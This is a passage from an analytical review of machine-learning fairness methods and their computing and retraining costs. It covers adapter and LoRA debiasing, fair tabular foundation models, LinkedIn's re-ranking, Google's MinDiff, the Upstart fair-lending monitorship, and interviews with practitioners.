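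Subnetworks are convenient when a team adds a sensitive attribute. On a dataset of tweets, Hauzenberger and colleagues trained separate subnetworks for gender and age, then added both to the same finished model. Accuracy in recovering gender fell from 70.4% to 57.7%, and in recovering age group from 53.6% to 32.0%, where chance is 20%. Task accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.3%. The method of Kumar and colleagues would require a new adapter and a new fusion layer for a new attribute.

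Kumar and colleagues call control over the strength of debiasing "crucial for the broad adoption" of these models. They argue that a company would otherwise have to keep several large models in service. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence from companies. Both studies also measure hidden information rather than a gap in decisions. Hauzenberger and colleagues leave the effect on other definitions of fairness to future work.

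Zhou, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *FairNet*, did measure equalized odds. They add a small detector that estimates whether an input belongs to the disadvantaged group, and a LoRA module that changes the model only when the detector responds. Overall accuracy does not fall as long as

TPR / FPR ≥ ((1 − p) / p) · (accuracy lost by the majority / accuracy gained by the minority)

TPR is the share of the minority that the detector flags, FPR is the share of the majority that it flags, and p is the minority's share of the population. The losses and gains are those the module would cause if it applied to everyone in a group. In a hypothetical case where p = 10%, the majority loses 2 points and the minority gains 10, the detector must flag minority members at least 1.8 times as often as others for the total gains to offset the total losses.

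On CelebA, with blond hair as the sensitive attribute and group labels for only part of the training data, the equalized odds gap fell from 10.6 to 5.6 points and accuracy rose from 95.8% to 95.9%. A hate speech test used race and gender, which are more typical sensitive attributes. A module for race reduced BERT-Base's equalized odds gap by race from 20.1 to 11.2 points. Adding a module for gender then reduced the gender gap from 12.6 to 8.2, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 points throughout. With a smaller model, the gender module narrowed the equalized odds gap but widened the demographic parity gap from 7.6 to 12.9 points, so an existing module may not help if a team changes its fairness definition.

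A small module does not always make the trade-off level adjustable after training. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a LoRA method for models that answer questions about images, sets the balance through weights in the training loss, so changing it requires another round of fine-tuning. *From Data to Fair Decisions* (Sulaiman, 2026) similarly trains one extra layer inside a frozen network under a fairness constraint.

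*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes a more flexible approach, which fine-tunes a model for each demographic subgroup, records how the weights changed, multiplies the combined changes by a single number, and adds the result to the original model. Changing that number moves the model along the trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness without further training. On hate speech data, a broad range of values matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with smaller gaps between subgroups, including for Llama 2, a large language model. Adding the changes for only one subgroup was less reliable, and adding those for Native Americans could widen the gaps.

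### A tabular model with fairness in its pretraining

A tabular foundation model makes predictions for a new dataset without being trained on it. For example, a lender gives the model past loans with their outcomes as context, along with the new applicants, and the model returns predictions in a single pass. Because the lender never trains the model, the lender has no training objective to add a fairness penalty to. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) adds the penalty during pretraining instead.

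FairTFM learned from 300,000 artificial datasets of 150 rows each. For each dataset, the training procedure removed one random feature from the inputs and treated it as the sensitive attribute. One output of the model predicts the outcome and another predicts the attribute. The second output learns to predict the attribute accurately, but its training signal reaches the shared layers with the sign reversed, so those layers learn to make the attribute hard to predict. A weight λ sets the strength of this effect.

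Kenfack and colleagues tested the model on 120 tasks from American census surveys, one for each combination of five predictions, three sensitive attributes and eight states. The table gives average accuracy and average gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5, a leading tabular foundation model | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 | 9.8 |
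| XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 13.4 | 9.4 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 7.2 | 2.5 |

At λ = 0.7, FairTFM was as accurate as logistic regression, and its fairness gaps were more than a quarter smaller. At λ = 25, its average equal opportunity gap was about a quarter of TabPFN-2.5's, but its accuracy was 8 points lower. FairTFM's deliberately small network may explain part of the difference from TabPFN-2.5.

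A new dataset or sensitive attribute requires no new pretraining. The lender marks the attribute in the past loans but doesn't need to supply it for new applicants. A new trade-off level may require pretraining, because each λ had its own run. Kenfack and colleagues write that one pretrained model can cover several trade-offs without retraining, but the points on their curves come from copies saved during runs with different values of λ. A lender can choose among the saved copies, and would need a new run if none were suitable. Switching from demographic parity to equalized odds doesn't change the model, since it is trained to hide the attribute rather than to satisfy either definition.

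They also compared FairTFM with the reductions method, applied to XGBoost, on 12 other tasks. The reductions method took 1,188 runs (33 settings with three seeds each, for every task), whereas one copy of FairTFM served all the tasks. At λ = 0.7, FairTFM had an average demographic parity gap of 4.9 points, compared with 6.2 for the best reductions setting, but it was 2.5 points less accurate.

The fairness results in this comparison are doubtful. The reductions method left a gap of 6.8 points at a tolerance of 0.01 and 6.6 points at 0.9. A tolerance of 0.9 permits almost any gap, so it should have reproduced ordinary XGBoost's 10-point gap. The setting that varied probably did not control the permitted gap. The experiments also leave out group thresholds, which might have been the strongest competitor if applied to TabPFN-2.5's more accurate scores.

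### Fine-tuning and correction at inference in language models

Reducing bias in a language model takes computation either once, during fine-tuning, or at inference, each time the model answers. *Fairness Mediator* timed both approaches on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The fine-tuning method used LoRA on text with the groups swapped, such as "she" for "he". The paper's own method trains small classifiers to predict social groups from the model's internal values. During each answer, it adjusts those values until the classifiers assign every group the same probability. The times below are averages over nine sensitive attributes.

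| Method | Preparation per attribute | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 0.050 s |
| Instruction in the prompt | None | 0.050 s |
| Self-Debias, which changes how the model picks words | None | 0.153 s |
| Model editing | 3,171 min | 0.074 s |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 908 min | 0.175 s |
| Fairness Mediator | 2.3 min | 0.152 s |

Preparing all nine attributes would take 136 hours with LoRA and about 20 minutes with Fairness Mediator. Across three models and the three attributes with the most severe bias, Fairness Mediator also reduced bias scores more, by 78% on questions with enough information to answer and 89% on ambiguous ones, compared with 35% and 54% for LoRA.

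The measured time per question, however, favors the inference method, because the researchers calculated the LoRA matrices separately for every answer. A team can instead add B · A to the original weights once and return to roughly 0.050 seconds. Fairness Mediator would then take 0.102 seconds longer per question, and after about 530,000 questions this extra time would cancel out the time it saved in preparation. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly, while an internal tool might never reach it.

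Other measurements of the overhead at inference vary widely:

- *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) switches off selected neurons, which added 1.3 milliseconds to each turn of a conversation, or about 5%.
- *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a second model to score possible next words. On GPT-4o-mini it roughly doubled the computation, although it intervened on only 13% of words. It needs no access to the weights, so it also suits customers of a vendor that keeps its model closed.
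- In *Debias It Yourself*, asking the model to revise its first answer doubled the response time, while LoRA still needed only one pass.
- For an image generator, *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 3.6 hours of preparation per family of prompts, and 3.3 seconds per image instead of 1.8.

These figures weaken Sakata and Fukuchi's example of a company whose fairness guidelines change after it launches a large language model. Retraining the whole network may well be infeasible, but the company could try a LoRA module in less than a day or an inference method within minutes. Checking that the model still works properly could take longer than either.

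### Where group fairness definitions fail for generated text

A language model that labels comments as hateful or harmless is a classifier, so demographic parity and equalized odds apply to it as they do to a loan model. These metrics are harder to apply to a model that writes text, because it gives no yes-or-no decision. Suppose a company uses one to write reference letters. To measure demographic parity, someone must first decide which letters count as strong. If one reviewer calls 70% of the men's letters strong and 60% of the women's, the gap is 10 percentage points, but a second reviewer with a different standard may find none. Equal opportunity is even harder to measure, because it compares only people who deserve a strong letter, and the company has no record of who they are.

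The group can also be ambiguous. In a loan decision, A describes the applicant, but a chatbot's answer can be unfair to a group it mentions, regardless of who asked the question, and the definitions in this form have no term for that group.

Researchers often avoid these problems by giving the model multiple-choice questions. *Fairness Mediator* uses a test in which the model chooses between two social groups and "unknown", and the bias score depends on how often its answers match a stereotype. If 60 of 100 answers other than "unknown" match one, the score on questions that give enough information to answer is 2 × 0.60 − 1, or 20%. This test uses the language model as a classifier again, so a good score doesn't show that the letters or stories it writes would be fair.

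Making every group equally likely can also produce wrong answers. When a passage said that a boy was good at mathematics, the corrected model sometimes answered that the girl was. Such overcorrection contributed to a 3.6% fall in accuracy on the test, compared with a 4.3% fall for LoRA.

Group thresholds, the cheapest remedy for tabular data, also cannot be used on generated text, because a letter has no score to compare with a cut-off. A team can still generate several letters and choose among them, but it needs a way to judge their fairness and must pay to generate the extra text.

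## Reports from deployed systems

A few companies and public agencies have publicly described how they tried to make a deployed system fairer, and sometimes why they chose one method over another. LinkedIn adjusted its search results after its models had scored them. Google changed how it trains its models, which is the clearest example of in-processing in everyday use.

### Re-ranking at LinkedIn

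LinkedIn Recruiter is a search tool that ranks potential candidates for a job. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a step that LinkedIn added after the ranking models in 2018 to make the results representative by gender. If 40% of the people who match a search are women, about 40% of the first ten, 25 or 100 results should be women. Geyik and colleagues relate this to equal opportunity, on the rough assumption that everyone who matches the search is qualified.

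For a group with share p, the first k places must include at least p × k of its members, rounded down. The algorithm fills the places one at a time. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, its best-scoring remaining candidate gets the place. Otherwise the place goes to the best-scoring candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum, which is p × k rounded up. Suppose the first four places have gone to three men and one woman, and the first five must include at least two women. A woman then gets the fifth place even if the next man has a higher score.

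LinkedIn spent three weeks testing a re-ranking method meant to make search results representative by gender. The test covered hundreds of thousands of recruiters, and half of them, chosen at random, saw the re-ranked results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. On average, the less favoured gender's share of the top 100 rose from about 77% of its target to about 99%. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before and received about as many positive replies. LinkedIn then introduced the re-ranking for all Recruiter users.

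Geyik and colleagues give three practical reasons for correcting the results instead of changing the training. The same correction works with any ranking model, so LinkedIn can reuse it in similar products. LinkedIn also filters results after the model has scored them, for instance to remove employees of the recruiter's own company, so a correction is more effective as the last step. Engineers can also build the re-ranking as a separate service, with little change to existing components.

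Training time is not on this list. The closest thing to it is a remark that LinkedIn's models and features were likely to keep changing, which made bias harder to remove during training. This is almost the reverse of the usual complaint about retraining, because LinkedIn expected to change its models for other reasons and would have had to make each new one fair again.

Computing time counted against one alternative, a method by Singh and Joachims that solves an optimization problem for every search while the recruiter waits for the page to load. The problem has about N² variables for N candidates, or a million for 1,000 candidates. But this method also works on the scores of a finished model, so it adds no computing time to training.

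### Fairness penalties at Google

LinkedIn could re-rank by gender because it had inferred its candidates' genders. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe a Google classifier that predicts whether content breaks a product policy. Only a small number of users had shared their demographic details, so Google could not set a separate threshold for each group, but it could still use those users' records in training.

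The harmful mistake here is a false positive, which penalises a user who has broken no rule, so the researchers compared false positive rates. For one group, which they do not name, the rate was 5.3 times that of everyone else. Part of the difference arose because the group had more borderline content, about which human reviewers were also uncertain. The researchers' comparison of models, which seems to allow for this, starts from a lower ratio:

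| Model | Group 1's false positive rate, relative to everyone else's |
|---|---|
| Original linear model | 2.62 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 1.44 |
| Same network with adversarial training | 1.04 |
| Same network with a correlation penalty | 1.05 |

The largest improvement came from a better ordinary network, trained without any fairness method. For a second group, however, this network lowered the ratio but raised the false positive rate, both for that group and for other users. Adding a penalty for the second group lowered its ratio to 1.11 but not its false positive rate.

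Adversarial training and the fairness penalty worked about equally well. Google's researchers preferred the penalty because adversarial training was sometimes unstable and hard to do reliably. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results, so they evidently had enough computing capacity for one more training run.

Equal error rates mean less when the labels used to measure them are biased. Beutel and colleagues assumed that their human reviewers were unbiased and acknowledged that they could not easily check this. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which draws on experience with large production systems, lists the same assumption among those that may be unreasonable in practice. A team that doubts its labels has reason to avoid a penalty based on error rates, even if the model trains quickly.

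Google's second case is a recommender system. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied whether it was unfair to a subgroup that made up about 0.2% of items. They took pairs of items, one from the subgroup and one from outside it, where the user had clicked on one of the two, and counted how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. It did so 35.6% more often when the clicked item came from outside the subgroup. If the rate for subgroup items were 50%, for example, the rate for other items would be about 68%.

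Training with a penalty on this difference reduced the advantage to 2.6%. Some of the improvement came from ranking the other items less accurately. Overall user engagement did not change in most of the live tests. The system had group labels for only a small percentage of items, so correcting for group at the time of recommendation was impossible here as well.

To get the data the penalty needed, Google ran an experiment on a small share of requests. It picked two relevant items at random, showed them in the second and third places in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked. Most of these requests produced no click on either item, so a smaller service might find it harder to collect enough clicks than to pay for the training.

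Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, replaced the correlation penalty with the comparison of whole score distributions that MinDiff is now known for. The change narrowed the gap between groups in two systems without making either worse at its main task. In a production classifier, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the old penalty and 2.82 times with the new one. In a recommender, the old penalty had cut the total gap by 60%, and the new one cut the remainder by 65%, for a total reduction of 86%.

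By November 2020, Google had introduced fairness improvements in several classifiers that moderate content, according to *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (Prost and Beutel, 2020). Prost and Beutel list three difficulties in spreading fairness methods across many products: scarce demographic data, ease of use, and the need to preserve accuracy. Computing is not on the list, but it is related to ease of use. Their earlier adversarial method too often caused models to break down during training, which slowed product teams and made new teams "wary". Every failed run uses machine time, but the teams seem to have been put off because they could not rely on the method.

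### Whether scheduled retraining explains Google's choice

In-processing may add little to Google's computing costs because the company retrains its models anyway. The recommender studied by Beutel and colleagues is "continuously trained" on users' recent behaviour, and adding a fairness penalty to such a system does not require a separate training run.

A rough calculation suggests that the remaining extra work, in each training step, is small. If each step uses 1,000 ordinary examples and the penalty needs another 100 whose groups are known, sending the extra examples through the network adds about 10% to the computation. The MinDiff penalty then compares the scores in pairs, which takes 7,500 simple calculations for 50 examples from each group. A large network needs millions of calculations for a single example, so the comparison adds very little.

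This makes the explanation plausible, but the only direct evidence for it is one phrase about one recommender. None of Google's four accounts reports training times. Even with continuous training, a team still has to try several penalty weights, and if it tests each one on live users, it has to keep several versions of the model running.

Google also had many skilled staff. The MinDiff announcement credits 25 people, including the two who wrote it, with the research and the software, which took several years and "multiple iterations". Their salaries would have paid for a lot of processor time. Other companies can now use the library for free, but they still have to integrate it themselves.

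### The search for a fairer lending model at Upstart

Upstart, an American lending platform, uses machine learning and data on applicants' education to approve and price loans for several banks. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that the education data could harm borrowers of colour. The three organisations appointed a civil-rights law firm as an independent monitor. The firm tested Upstart's model with the help of statisticians and published four reports.

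The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. A ratio below 0.90 that chance could not explain led to a search for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the lender's needs with less harm to the group. A team can look for one by dropping variables, changing settings or training with a fairness penalty.

In the third report of *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor, Relman Colfax, found that the ratio of Black applicants' approval rate to that of their comparison group was below the limit of 0.90, as it had been the year before. Women and Hispanic applicants were also approved less often than their comparison groups, but their ratios were above 0.90. The monitor found what "would likely have been a viable alternative model" with smaller disparities for Black applicants. Upstart updated its model before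 the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor recommended that Upstart repeat the search for alternatives on the new model and on later ones.

Upstart evidently retrained or replaced its model routinely, so a requirement to retrain would hardly have been an obstacle in itself. Outside experts needed longer to analyse the model's results than Upstart kept the model in use.

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including criteria for searching for alternative models. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the parties could not agree on how accurate an alternative has to be. For example, if the existing model scores 0.80 on some measure of accuracy but could easily score anywhere from 0.79 to 0.81 on new applicants, the monitor would accept a fairer model that is likely to score 0.795, because that is within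 the range. Upstart objected that this would reduce its models' accuracy too much.

The monitor was not persuaded by Upstart's technical arguments, but conceded that a court might require a fairer model to match the existing model's measured accuracy. It warned that lenders applying this strict standard may "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model. They could therefore search for one after every update without ever replacing their model.

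The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) likewise gives accuracy as Upstart's reason for refusing. According to Upstart's published copy of the announcement, the company offered its own alternative, which it expected to reduce the disparities substantially, but the monitor did not validate that claim. The final report's summary of the dispute covers accuracy and the law but does not mention computing.

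### What American law allows lenders to do

Upstart could have used group thresholds, lowering the required score for Black applicants until the approval rates were close enough. This would have been far simpler than searching for a new model. But Relman Colfax explains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act prohibit lenders, with limited exceptions, from using race, sex and other protected characteristics as variables in a credit model. A threshold that depends on the applicant's race uses race in the decision just as directly.

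The prohibition also covers close proxies, which are variables that are predictive solely or largely because they correlate with a protected characteristic. Some of Upstart's variables predicted quite well whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor did not classify them as proxies because it did not find that their correlation with age was the main reason they predicted repayment.

FRAPPÉ's added correction might be more likely to fail such a test, since on the Adult data it was highly correlated with sex and existed only to reduce the gap between the sexes. A model trained with a fairness penalty could learn a similar adjustment internally, where it would be harder to detect. The monitor tested individual input variables and acknowledged that its method could miss proxies that a model creates by combining them.

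The duty to look for alternatives comes from the separate doctrine of disparate impact, which applies even when a lender does not intend to discriminate. A lender whose model harms a protected group can defend it by showing a legitimate business need, but may still be liable if an alternative would meet the same need with less harm. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) describes the requirements for such an alternative as legally ill-defined. On the strictest reading, the alternative must be "equally effective" as well as less harmful. There is also no simple numerical test. The rule that one group's rate should be at least 80% of another's comes from employment guidelines, and Narla notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not adopt it.

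Federal pressure on lenders has weakened since the monitor's last report. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders now face less risk from federal regulators if they never search for a fairer model. Neither measure permits lenders to use race or sex in the decision, so separate thresholds for each group are still not an easy substitute.

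### Wrong cut-offs in public-policy projects

A fairness method can also fail because it solves a slightly different problem from the agency's. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) compared methods on three projects with governments and a fourth that used public data from the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose. They never deployed the DonorsChoose model. The government projects had reached different stages, and the housing model had gone through a four-month field trial.

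| Project | What the model predicts | Number selected | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail among people with mental health needs | 500 | Race |
| San José, California | Serious housing violations | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| El Salvador | Students leaving school | 10,000 | Age relative to school grade |
| DonorsChoose | Classroom appeals that miss their funding goal | 1,000 | Poverty level |

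Each project aimed to offer help or an inspection to a fixed number of cases with the highest predicted risk. The fairness measure was equal opportunity. Ordinary models produced disparities of 30 to 100%.

The in-processing method was a version of the constraint by Zafar and colleagues, set to remove almost all of the difference between the groups. It reduced the disparities only slightly in three projects and made them considerably worse for the students in El Salvador. Lamba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in cut-offs. The method makes the groups equal at the model's ordinary decision boundary, usually a probability of 0.5, but an agency that can help only 500 people uses a much higher cut-off, where the constraint has no direct effect.

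Suppose a model flags everyone with a risk above 0.5, and the people flagged account for 60% of future jail bookings in each racial group. The county can contact only the 500 people with the highest scores, who all score above 0.8. Those 500 might account for 30% of future bookings in one group and 15% in the other, even though the model satisfied the constraint perfectly in training.

The researchers left Fairlearn out of the comparison because it returned only yes-or-no predictions. If such a model flagged 5,000 people, the county would have to choose 500 of them at random and would lose much of the benefit of prediction. Choosing a fixed number of cases was the most common task in the researchers' more than 100 projects with governments and charities. The available in-processing methods were a poor fit for these agencies, regardless of running time.

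Group-specific cut-offs improved fairness in all four projects and removed the disparities entirely in most cases, with almost no loss of precision. The agencies' limited capacity helped, because when there are many more high-risk people than places, an agency can replace some people from one group with equally risky people from another.

Computing was not scarce in these projects. The settings listed for the housing model give 594 combinations, and the researchers repeated the training for successive periods. Since they could train hundreds of ordinary models for 4,593 properties, they could probably have tried a fairness penalty as well. Choosing the fairest of the existing models takes no further training, but in the crowdfunding project, removing the disparity this way meant losing nearly half of the precision, and in the housing project it did not reduce the disparity at all.

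### When another company trains the model

Many organisations that use a model cannot train it. Upstart supplies a common model to several banks and investors, each with its own applicants and rules for pricing and approval. A partner bank that wanted smaller disparities could change its rules. But it would presumably have to persuade Upstart to add a fairness penalty, however large the bank's own computing budget, and the new model would affect the other partners too.

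If a vendor returns a risk score, the customer can set its own thresholds where the law allows, but it can do much less with only a yes or no.

Even a successful correction may not last. Narla gives the hypothetical example of a credit model that passes a fairness check at launch and is retrained six months later. Its accuracy stays the same, so nobody notices that the gap between groups has grown. A customer that depends on a vendor's model has to check its thresholds after each update. Narla does not measure how many production teams depend on a vendor in this way.

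### Who publishes and what they leave out

LinkedIn and Google published accounts of mostly successful projects, written by their own employees. A company that abandoned in-processing because the computing cost too much would have little reason to publish a paper about it. Upstart is an exception because it let a critical outsider examine its model, but only after civil-rights groups had complained.

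The companies also withheld figures that would help settle the question of cost. Beutel and colleagues gave only ratios between groups because the tests were sensitive, and the monitor removed commercially sensitive information from the public versions of its reports. The reasons these organisations gave are still informative, because engineers who had struggled with training time could have said so without embarrassment. They instead cited missing group labels, unstable training, accuracy, and systems that were awkward to change.

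## Interviews and surveys of product teams

Interviews and surveys are the most direct evidence of what stops teams from using fairness methods, because employees sometimes describe failed fairness projects to researchers who promise anonymity. The two works that Ţifrea and colleagues cite for their statement that retraining and related challenges are important obstacles to adoption are both interview or survey studies.

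### Veale and Binns on missing data and knowledge

The abstract of *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (Veale and Binns, 2017) describes two obstacles to making machine learning fairer. Organisations may not hold data on gender, ethnicity, sexuality or disability, for legal, institutional or commercial reasons. They may also lack the knowledge and capacity to recognise and manage unfairness that arises from how a whole system works. The abstract does not mention computing costs or retraining.

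Veale and Binns propose three remedies. A trusted third party could store the sensitive data and help build fairness constraints into a model without revealing anyone's details. Organisations could share their experience on an online platform. Teams without sensitive data could look for suspicious patterns with algorithms that need no group labels, and then test selected cases.

The first proposal would let a lender use in-processing even if it can't or won't store its borrowers' ethnicity. It wouldn't reduce the number of training runs, and it might make each one longer, since the lender and the third party would have to cooperate during training.

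### What Holstein and colleagues asked

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of what commercial product teams need to build fairer systems. The researchers interviewed 35 people from 25 teams at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' problems were.

In the main interviews, the researchers went through each stage of development, from collecting data to correcting a finished product, and asked about times when fairness had become a problem. They also asked interviewees to imagine returning to those moments with an oracle that could answer any question. Interviewees could therefore complain about slow or repeated training without being prompted.

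Holstein and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts, who passed the invitation on to coworkers. For the interviews, the researchers also approached teams whose products had been in the news for unfair behaviour. They acknowledge that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. Such people are more likely than average to have tried a fairness method and run into its costs, so the sample is fairly well suited to finding complaints about retraining.

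### What the teams did about unfairness

About 82 survey respondents, 49% of the 63% who were asked, said their team had found a possible fairness problem. Only about 56, or 21% of all respondents, said their team had tried to fix one.

Of those 56 respondents, 73% (about 41) were on teams that had collected more training data, the most common remedy. Using the extra data normally involves retraining the model, which suggests that teams could usually manage one more training run. It is weaker evidence about in-processing, which may take several runs to find a suitable penalty weight.

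Some teams avoided training altogether. One image-captioning system often labelled female doctors as nurses, so its developers replaced both words with "healthcare professional". Such a change takes little computing, so a team might prefer it to training with a fairness penalty.

### The closest evidence for a retraining problem

Holstein and colleagues mention "changing the objective function", which is in-processing, only once, in a list of possible remedies that teams find hard to choose between. They do not report anyone saying that changing the fairness definition or adding a sensitive attribute would force the team to retrain its model.

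The closest thing to a complaint about retraining came from a developer of image-captioning software, whose team had to guess how many more images it needed to correct a fairness problem. The guesses were often wrong, which wasted time, "especially when it takes two weeks to get an answer".

Holstein and colleagues do not break down the two weeks, which may include collecting and labelling images as well as training. If training took most of that time, testing eight penalty weights for an in-processing method one after another could take this team up to 16 weeks. But the developer was describing the search for enough data, and wanted to know "how much was enough". Faster training would have helped, as would a better estimate of how much data the team needed.

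Teams did care about the time and resources that remedies in general required. Several interviewees had wasted a lot of both on remedies that did not work, and wanted help finding the cheapest one that was likely to work. Among respondents whose teams had tried to fix a problem, 54% said that help comparing remedies would be very or extremely useful. Costs differed between teams. One developer described data collection as a last resort because it was expensive, while a product manager on another team, working on the same kind of software, said that their team usually started with it.

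Concern about side effects also deterred some teams from changing their models. The developer who described the two-week wait had seen changes to data or models improve the team's fairness measures but unexpectedly make the product worse for some users. In the survey, 71% said that tools for predicting side effects on users would be very or extremely useful. To limit the risk, several teams made small local fixes, such as blocking particular outputs, instead of changing the model. A fairness penalty changes all the parameters at once, so this concern could discourage in-processing even if training took no extra time or computing power.

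These findings support the broad claim that time and money influence how teams respond to unfairness, but they do not show that retraining for a new fairness setting stops anyone from adopting a method. There is stronger evidence for another challenge that Ţifrea and colleagues list, the need for access to data. Holstein and colleagues report that many teams could not apply existing methods because the methods require each person's demographic details, and the abstract by Veale and Binns describes the same difficulty.

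### Missing demographic data

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations, mostly American technology companies. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier to using fairness techniques. The interviews were about demographic data, so this result can't be compared directly with the number of people who complained about computing in other studies. However, the same barrier came up in the more open interviews by Holstein and colleagues.

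Companies that collected their own data almost always had users' gender and age. Outside hiring, healthcare and some financial services, few teams had direct access to data on race. One reason is that European data protection law requires extra safeguards for data on race, and American companies with European customers often apply the same caution everywhere. A social media employee said that whenever the team presented a fairness assessment, people asked why race was missing.

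In-processing can work when only part of the training data has group labels, but group thresholds need a label for every decision. A team with no labels can use neither, and it can't measure the gap these methods are meant to reduce.

The sectors that Andrus and colleagues describe differ in when such data is available:

| Sector | Data available for training | Data available for decisions |
|---|---|---|
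| Hiring software | Special datasets with reliable labels, mostly from client companies | Rarely usable, for legal and practical reasons |
| American mortgages | Lenders must collect it, but the engineers interviewed had no access | The law prohibits using race or sex, with limited exceptions |
| Other American consumer credit | Lenders mostly can't collect it, so compliance staff estimate race | The law prohibits using race or sex, with limited exceptions |
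| Healthcare | Often available, because treatment requires it | Often available |

Hiring software is the best fit for in-processing because its developers have labels while they build the model but lose them once it is in use. The interviewees from this sector corrected their models before deployment, although Andrus and colleagues do not specify how.

For financial products where lenders can't ask about race, compliance teams estimate it from a person's surname and address. They test each finished model and send it back if it appears to discriminate. The engineers don't see the estimates. One engineer believed the company wanted to keep the test a "black box", partly so that nobody could design a model to get around it.

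This arrangement rules out a fairness penalty, because engineers without the group labels can't calculate the gap between groups during training. It may also lead to more retraining. An engineer whose model is sent back has to change something, retrain and resubmit it without knowing how much each change affected the groups. With the labels, the engineer could include the gap in the training objective and reduce it directly. In this case the missing labels would cause the repeated training, and a faster computer would shorten each run without showing the engineer what to change.

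More money would solve only part of the data problem. Some interviewees said that more detailed or representative data cost too much and took too long to obtain. Companies also feared that asking users about race would look suspicious, or that discovering discrimination without a plan to correct it would expose them to lawsuits. Several interviewees doubted that their own employers would keep such data from being used for other purposes.

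### When a team wants to add a group

Adding a sensitive attribute is one of the changes supposed to make in-processing expensive. Andrus and colleagues found that a substantial minority of the practitioners they interviewed had to abandon work on groups that company policy did not cover. A researcher at a technology company recalled that after tests revealed a problem for one group, the policy team asked why anyone was testing for it.

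These teams never started a training run with the changed fairness setting because they first had to decide which groups mattered. One product manager said almost nobody felt they had the authority to make that decision. A small team can't investigate every combination of attributes, so some practitioners relied on written complaints from users to decide where to look.

A team could also find a problem but be unable to get approval to correct it. Practitioners often had to show that a fairness project would improve one of the company's main metrics. Many projects had no obvious effect on those metrics, and the company might drop them if practitioners couldn't persuade managers in some other way. A faster training method would not have helped them make that argument.

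### Interviews with ordinary development teams in 2025

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people with practical experience of AI projects across 23 countries. Most worked in teams of four to 12. The researchers left the word "fairness" out of their invitations to try to reach a more typical group, because people who volunteer for a study about fairness have usually thought about it already.

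Some of the 26 interviewees had never heard of model fairness, and the interviewers had to explain it. One said that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. When asked how they promoted fairness, 11 reported no technique at all. Seven worked on the data, such as by balancing the number of examples from each group.

Only two of the techniques described were applied to the model. One was an analysis of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and the other was the use of software that shows which features influence a prediction. Neither is in-processing in itself, and the published results don't describe anyone training a model with a fairness penalty.

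The interviewers also asked what made fairness difficult to identify and apply. They sorted the answers into four groups:

| Difficulty | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Data, including imbalance, missing groups and restricted access | 12 |
| Unclear definitions or measures of fairness | 4 |
| Behaviour of the model | 3 |
| Lack of time | 1 |

Neither computing nor retraining is a separate category. An interviewee in the third group called fine-tuning "a big concern" and may have meant its computing cost, but the quotation includes no explanation. The only complaint about time was about the time available for fairness work in general. Boufaied and colleagues also asked about difficulties in checking whether a system was fair, and the most common answer was again data, given by ten people.

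Deadlines came up more often when the interviewers asked how teams balanced fairness against other goals. Sixteen interviewees said fairness played no part in these decisions. One called it "the last priority", behind the delivery date. Another six treated fairness as negotiable, which could mean delivering the product on time and telling the customer some fairness problems remained.

Such teams would not welcome a fairness method that is slow to train, because it could delay delivery, but most would probably not use a fast one either. A data science manager said that other work would take priority unless fairness was an explicit product requirement. An ML developer said the project had involved no trade-off because it had no fairness requirement.

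Many interviewees worked on applications such as wireless communication, remote sensing or traffic prediction, where demographic groups may matter less than they do in lending, so their lack of interest in fairness methods doesn't show how a bank would behave.

### A review of 161 studies in 2026

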